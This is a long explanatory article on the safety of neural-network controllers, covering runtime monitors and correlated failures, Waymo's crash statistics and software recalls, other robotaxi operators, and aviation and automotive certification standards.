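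10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

| Share of failures that also defeat the monitor | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If 1% of failures are shared, making the monitor otherwise flawless only improves the failure rate from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. To reach the airliner target of 10⁻⁹, fewer than one in 100,000 failures would have to be shared.

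The share of network failures that the monitor misses is hard to measure because only network failures provide information about it. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 0.1%, testers must observe about 3,000 network failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, that takes 30 million hours. Testers can provoke failures faster in a simulator, but only those it can produce.

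A test that shows no joint failures can be badly misleading. Butler and Finelli imagine a system in which three versions of a program vote. Each version fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, and joint failures occur 10⁻⁵ times per hour. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

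### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter picks the majority's output. Its supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

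Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Some of these shared mistakes were easy to make. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

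The programs were small and written by students, but Butler and Finelli note that other experiments confirmed the result. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the usual explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably hard and the next program is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and two networks each fail in a tenth of those and never otherwise. Each fails once in 1,000 situations. Even if they fail independently within the hard situations, they fail together once in 10,000 situations, which is a hundred times the product of their failure rates.

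Redundancy still brought a considerable benefit on average in Knight and Leveson's data, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, but nobody can tell how large the benefit is for a particular system. Language models have now made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

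### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby get around the correlation by making a different claim about the monitor. They ask how likely it is that the monitor has any relevant fault at all. Only an imperfect monitor can miss a failure, and knowing that a monitor is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the network will fail in the next hour. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

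failure rate ≤ M + F × P.

Here F is the network's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the network and monitor share, such as a sensor. If F is 10⁻⁴ per hour and P is 10⁻³, then FP is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

The result is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about whether the monitor catches everything. The assessor gives that a 99.9% probability. If it's false, the monitor may catch nothing, and every aircraft that carries it could fail at the full rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

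Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a very simple or formally verified program. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the argument to missed deadlines in continuous control and get similar values. As a reason for caution, they cite a method for checking the timing of messages on a car's internal network, which researchers "proved" in 1994 and manufacturers used for at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. The flaw turned out not to cause missed deadlines.

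Such proofs now take less work, because language models can write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary programs. A monitor is conventional code, so the same tools should help lower P. However, a proof that a monitor never crashes with a memory error doesn't show that 27.8 metres is the right threshold, and no proof about its code reduces M.

### False alarms

Every monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. If a car's monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car will brake hard unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving, and a lorry close behind could hit it.

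Littlewood and Rushby describe how a monitor nearly caused a crash in 1997. American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, had stalled and was rolling violently. As its designers had specified, the monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and as evidence of a failed data connection. It reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

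Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real warnings. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer used its signal only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring properties taken from the safety case (the structured argument that the whole system is safe), such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks, because every component can meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

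### Voting at every step

Voting has recently had a striking success with language models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move separately and repeatedly, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

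1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ without voting, 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and their system made no mistakes.

The formula assumes that repeated answers err independently. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independence predicts. After they discarded such answers, the errors were nearly independent, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

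The assumption that repeated queries err independently fails for most controllers. A network with fixed weights gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so repeating the query adds nothing. If a network were wrong on one image in 1,000 and its errors were independent across queries, voting until one answer led by three votes (k = 3) would reduce the error rate to one in a billion. If the network is always wrong on those images, as with pale trailers in low sun, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Voting makes things worse on inputs where the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time on some input, voting with k = 3 gives the right answer only 23% of the time.

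Using different networks helps less than one might hope, at least for text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If the errors of N models have correlation ρ, averaging their answers is equivalent to averaging only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 on numerical estimates, which makes 30 models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Driving networks may behave differently, but they also learn from similar data and often share a camera.

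### Safety layers around driving models

Driving companies disagree about how much to build around an end-to-end model. Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its software that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that human judgement is extremely hard to write down as rules, for example when a car can either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He also argued that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information, such as whether an animal by the road seems about to cross.

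Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, advocates explicit safety checks. In 2017 its researchers published formulas for the distances a car must keep, which limit what any planner may do. In 2024 it proposed a design with a primary system, a fallback system and a "guardian" that checks the primary system's output. If the guardian rejects that output, the car uses the fallback system's instead. One wrong part can't cause a failure, so the design gives the protection of a two-out-of-three vote. It also works for outputs like the shape of a lane, on which three systems would never agree exactly. As with any vote, the benefit depends on how often two parts fail together.

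Waymo and Nvidia both pair a learned driving model with a separate safeguard. In 2025, Waymo described a large model that it can train end to end and a separate layer in the car that checks the planned paths. In early 2026, Nvidia presented a system that runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional driving program, which acts as the safeguard.

Elluswamy's example of steering around a puddle is a good argument against hand-coding a whole driving system, but a weaker one against a monitor, which only has to reject dangerous paths and can leave the choice between safe ones to the network. The monitor would still have to detect whether the oncoming lane is empty. A crude rule against crossing the centre line would block a sensible manoeuvre, while a rule with all the right exceptions would need perception nearly as good as the network's.

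### Shared perception and missing fallbacks

If the vision stage outputs 80 metres when the true gap is 20, the barrier filter above calculates that B is 41.7 metres and lets the car continue at full speed. The filter misses the error even though its formula is correct and its code may be proved. Littlewood and Rushby mention a real case of a shared weak point, the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data caused the accident, and there was no different program to back it up.

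A monitor with its own radar would catch many vision errors. But bridges and road signs also reflect radar, so designers often make a system ignore reflections from stationary objects to avoid false alarms. Both the vision system and the monitor could then miss a trailer standing across the road.

The strategy also requires a safe state that the fallback controller can reach. A slow delivery robot can usually stop. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway or in a tunnel may get hit from behind, so its fallback controller should pull over, which requires finding the hard shoulder and checking whether anyone is in the way. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. The harder the fallback task, the more the fallback controller has to perceive, and it may need a trained network as well.

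## The safety record of driverless cars in service

Several companies now run taxis without human drivers, so people can count crashes on real streets instead of predicting them. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has the largest record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo (2026) put the total through March at just over 220 million, so almost a fifth of the miles were driven between April and June.

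Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The table gives the crash counts that Waymo's published percentages imply, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
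| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |

Three serious crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would still have three or fewer 2.5% of the time, so the true reduction could be as small as 85%. The count could also rise, because Waymo waits for a police report before it classes a crash as serious, and marks the case "unknown" until one arrives.

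The intervals in the table assume that the human rate is exact. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so it is reasonable to ignore random error in that rate. But researchers' estimates of it could also be biased, and no interval would show that.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, then make three adjustments.

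The first adjustment is for location. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8, but a taxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.0. Waymo reweights the human rates in this way. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

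The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human data, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

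People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes by 47%, based on a federal estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ between cities and that it has no confidence interval for the 32%. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes them slightly too favourable to humans.

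Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and anyone can download them. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide without reaching it, the crash doesn't count. So if driverless cars caused more of these crashes than people do, the comparison wouldn't show it.

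### Objections and replies

The human average used as Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo says it uses this average because it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Alcohol plays a part in about 30% of US traffic deaths. If we remove 30% of serious crashes from the benchmark without removing any miles, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes only falls from 95% to 93%.

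The age of the cars doesn't explain much of Waymo's lower claim rate either. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so taxis travelling empty between customers don't seem to explain the fall in injury crashes.

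Waymo's own staff did much of the research behind the benchmark. Outsiders have also looked at it, and Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a prominent critic of the industry, argues that the cars have driven too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths, and that a good average doesn't excuse negligent driving in a particular situation.

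The benefit also varies a lot by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected at the human rate. Presumably, in many of those 88, another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, which a careful driver can only partly prevent.

### Deaths

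Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's distance. US fatal crashes involve about 1.5 vehicles each, so average drivers would have been in about four fatal crashes by Waymo's way of counting.

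Waymo's total of three serious crashes includes fatal ones, so its data contain at most three fatal crashes, unless some are still marked "unknown". The press had reported two by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian. Another car then hit the rider and drove off.

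Neither of the two fatal crashes looks like the Waymo's fault, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 21% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate runs from 6% to 170% of the human rate.

Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody dies. With two deaths, it rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo would need up to another year and a half to reach that at its current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, provided there are no further deaths. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 40 years at 4 million miles a week. For injuries, Waymo has already passed Kalra and Paddock's strictest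 threshold, 161 million miles.

A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably causes fewer deaths too, but how many fewer is unclear because the rare crashes that remain may be unusually severe. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, though these results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

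### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Austin's school district documented 19 cases and Atlanta's documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, a student was crossing the street.

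Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the road. The feature had not caused this before the release.

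Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the fixed cars handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district's lawyer wrote, as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

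On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The fix clearly did not end the problem. Most incidents came after it, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Waymo drove far more after the fix than before. At two million miles a week, the figure NHTSA gave in October 2025, the cars drove about 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the repair. They drove roughly seven times as many from then until June 2026. A fix that removed 80% of the errors per mile could still be followed by more incidents than came before it. NHTSA has not published the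 total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

None of this appears in Waymo's crash statistics, because the cars hit nobody. Waymo points out that the sensors for detecting people kept working as the cars passed the buses. But by the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass, at 95% confidence.

### Closed freeway lanes

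Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Fox News. The crash comparison excludes these rides because it covers only surface streets. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars drove into freeway construction zones on three days in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did so after passing signs that closed the ramps. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones closing a lane on 18 May. Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

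Waymo stopped its freeway rides, updated the software in June and resumed. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three cars drove into lanes closed by cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

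On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried the next day to pass police who were slowing traffic. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and paused freeway rides nationwide.

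On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which it was still working on a remedy. The other covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand, for which it had finished an update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

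Press reports give conflicting numbers of cars for these cases, mainly because they mix up different filings.

| Case | Date | Cars | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School-bus recall | December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless cars with the fifth-generation system |
| Construction-zone recall | July 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query | November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars in NHTSA's review of the first recall |
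| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls | November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

The query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall it examines, perhaps because Waymo has retired some. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that puts the November recalls at 3,871 cars, but that number probably comes from the July filing.

### Errors that every car shares

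The dates of the freeway incidents are strong evidence that the failures were systematic. Thirteen cars drove into construction zones within 38 days, twelve of them on two of those days. If the cars had failed independently at the same average rate, a day with seven or more incidents would occur about once in 12 million days. On 18 May, car after car misread the same arrangement of cones because they all ran the same software.

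For the same reason, a single school-bus violation cast doubt on the whole fleet. NHTSA opened its first investigation after one incident in Atlanta and judged that there had probably been others, partly because of the number of miles the cars had driven. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), another recall filing, describes a similar fault in which Waymo's cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

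In the school-bus case and some of the freeway cases, the software put a legitimate goal, such as not blocking a bus, ahead of a more important rule. Traffic law states these rules fairly precisely, so a runtime monitor could check them more easily than most other aspects of driving, though it would still have to recognise the bus or the cones.

### What remote staff contribute

Waymo's cars can request information from a human agent when the software can't interpret a situation confidently. The crash record therefore reflects the performance of both the software and the remote staff. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The company doesn't state on its safety page how often the cars request help or how often the answer prevents a mistake, so nobody outside the company can work out how the software would perform without help.

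Remote staff can also introduce errors. The National Transportation Safety Board described a case from Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A better neural network would not have prevented that violation, and some of the incidents after the November fix may have had similar causes.

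Many cars also share the same remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many first sent staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked intersections. A safety record from ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how the service will perform when a thousand cars need help at once. California has since adopted standards for remote staff, which are among the changes in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

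### A record of many programs

The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo defends pooling them, arguing that splitting the data by version would leave too little for statistical analysis and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Researchers commonly pool data in the same way when they study features such as automatic braking.

Pooling crash data across releases helps estimate how much Waymo has reduced crashes so far, but it is much less informative about the release that a passenger will ride in tomorrow. The release that caused the school-bus problem drove about 18 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, we would expect 0.2 serious crashes over that distance. If the release had been three times as dangerous as average, we would expect 0.6, with a 55% chance of none, so Waymo could replace such a release before the danger showed up in crash statistics.

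Waymo agrees that its crash statistics don't establish that a new release is safe enough. It judges that in a separate review before each release, supported by a safety case. The August 2025 release still went into service, and the fault was discovered on the road.

### Tesla and operators elsewhere

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began removing these employees from some cars in January 2026. It must report crashes to NHTSA under the same order as Waymo, but it had the crash descriptions in its 2025 reports withheld as confidential business information, so readers could not tell what the car had done. It also did not separate the miles driven with an employee on board from those without, which is necessary to calculate a driverless crash rate.

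In late 2025 Tesla reported about five million miles between major collisions for customers' cars using its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. Tesla's figure can't be compared with Waymo's because a human driver watches the system and takes over when it errs, so it measures the performance of the two together. Many of the miles are also on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and owners can choose to drive themselves when conditions look difficult.

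Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, reported in September 2023 that its cars had about 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over their first million driverless miles. Weeks later in San Francisco, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The vehicle hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and began a fallback manoeuvre, pulling over to the kerb and dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. A million miles was too little driving to show how the manoeuvre would work with a person under the car.

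The largest service outside the United States is probably Apollo Go, which the Chinese company Baidu runs in Wuhan and other cities. By late 2025, Baidu reported about 140 million kilometres without a driver and about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle and 0.05 counting only those in its own cars, so whether Baidu's record looks better or worse than Waymo's depends on which airbags Baidu counted. Chinese traffic also differs from American traffic, and China has no public crash database like NHTSA's that outsiders could use to check Baidu's figure. In August 2025, an Apollo Go car with a passenger on board drove into a construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was unhurt, so an injury count would not include this accident either.

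## Certification standards for aircraft, cars and industrial machines

US federal law doesn't require anyone to approve driving software in advance, so Waymo relied on its own review when it released the software that drove past school buses. An airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has accepted the evidence for its software. Rules for industrial machines, and for cars in other countries, mostly fall between these extremes.

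### Assurance levels in aviation

Aircraft designers first assess what would happen if a function failed. The worse the effect, the higher the assurance level of the software behind that function, and the more evidence its developers must produce. The aircraft software standard DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for each level. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it.

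| Worst effect of a failure | Guideline per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code that tests must cover | Will EASA accept a trained component? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision | Not yet |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision | Not yet |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement | Yes |
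| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No requirement | Yes |

Engineers compare hardware failure rates with the guideline probabilities. For software, the authorities rely on development assurance instead, and EASA notes in its machine learning guidance that software reliability is "not quantified per se".

### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA classifies AI systems by how much control people keep. A Level 1 system informs or advises. A Level 2 system can act by itself, but a person can override every decision, as when a pilot breaks off an automatic landing. A Level 3 system, such as a fully autonomous flight controller, operates with a limited human role or none.

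The current guidance, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA says it does not accept trained components at assurance levels A and B because its experience is limited and methods are lacking for meeting some of the harder objectives. It also does not accept networks that keep learning in service, and it limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to level D.

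EASA has not finished the binding rules, and the concept paper is not law. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which proposed general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those for airworthiness, unmanned aircraft and air traffic control.

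None of the guidance in force covers reinforcement learning, one of the two main ways to train a controller. In June 2026, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems to a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, and took comments until 12 August.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process for trained components, which it calls learning assurance, has two Vs side by side, forming a W. The first V ends with checks on the trained network, and the second ends with checks on the version that runs in the aircraft.

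One of EASA's own examples is a landing-guidance system from the company Daedalean. A network finds the runway in images from a forward-looking camera, and the system tells the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path and how uncertain that estimate is. It is meant for private aircraft that land on hard runways in clear daylight. For such a system, the process would go roughly as follows:

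1. The developers define the operating domain, such as the permitted runways, approach angles and weather. They add conditions that matter only to the network, such as image brightness and blur from vibration, and experts review the ranges. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), EASA gives no further guidance on how to define these domains.
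2. They set requirements for the data, including the origin of each image, the accuracy of the labels, and how well the images must cover the domain.
3. They collect and label the images and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing. No test image may appear in the other two sets. To check coverage, they can divide the domain into cells and count the images in each.
4. They choose a type of network, a training procedure and performance targets. They also have to give a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development.
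5. They train the network, compare versions on the validation set and repeat until one version meets the targets.
6. They measure this version on the test set. They also check that sensor noise doesn't upset it, and try it on fog, snow, images from outside the domain and inputs designed to fool it. If it fails and they retrain it, they may need a new test set.
7. They freeze the weights and convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, recording every change that could affect its behaviour.
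8. They repeat the tests on the converted network, first by itself and then on the aircraft's computer with the real sensors attached.
9. They review the checks themselves. The tests must have covered every requirement and every pair of conditions in the domain, and the complete system must then pass conventional verification.

Covering every pair of ranges is a compromise, because a test set usually can't cover every full combination. A domain with eight conditions, each divided into ten ranges, has 100 million cells, which no test set will fill, but only 2,800 combinations of two ranges, which is manageable. A test set can include all of these pairs and still contain no image of a wet runway with worn markings in low sun, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

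The numerical bound in step 4 is even harder to provide. EASA points to a formula from statistical learning theory for the gap between the error rate in development and the one in service:

gap < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N)

N is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d measures how many different patterns this type of network can fit. If d is 10,000, which is small for an image network, the developers need about 1.2 billion examples to bound the gap at one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to use with a reasonable amount of data. It suggests calculating a bound from a large separate test set instead, but this has the same limits as any failure-free test. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final report of a two-year research project on practical ways to meet objectives like this one.

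### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

Manufacturers want a single standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, as both agencies accept DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard uses a similar W-shaped process.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard has not yet been published. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, now shows it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

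The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which the training data come with correct answers. The developers must finish training before the system enters service, and the component can't be above level C. A network that imitates a pilot's recorded commands might qualify, but one trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, would not. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and a study of what the standard would need to cover it is due in June 2027.

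### The FAA's approach and what it has approved

The FAA handles new kinds of systems case by case, and each applicant negotiates an issue paper that records the evidence the FAA will accept. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the first notable case, from Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace. The company's small neural network suggests an efficient cruising altitude, which otherwise takes a lot of computation. Collins chose this level D function because the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice.

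The FAA approved the issue paper, so it has agreed how Collins can show that the network complies, which is a smaller step than approving a network to steer an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. But in a summary of its AI work for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed guidance, research and proposed rules, and no approved system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

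The FAA also worries that the joint standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the network, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

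### Road safety standards

Carmakers use several standards because each covers a different cause of danger.

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions in cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. Level D requires the strictest development methods and a rate of dangerous random hardware failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Nobody can take control of a driverless taxi, so engineers usually have to assume the worst rating for driver control. As in aviation, the numerical limit applies to hardware, while software must be developed through a prescribed process.

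ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a network overlooks a pale trailer although every part works as designed. Developers look for situations that the system handles dangerously, reduce the risk in the known ones, and then argue that the unknown ones add acceptably little risk. The standard requires a criterion for acceptable risk but lets developers choose it, for example by basing it on human crash statistics.

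ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to trained components. It requires safety requirements for the network, control of the data throughout their life, monitoring after release, and an argument that combines the evidence. As a "publicly available specification", it is provisional, and ISO must replace or withdraw it within six years.

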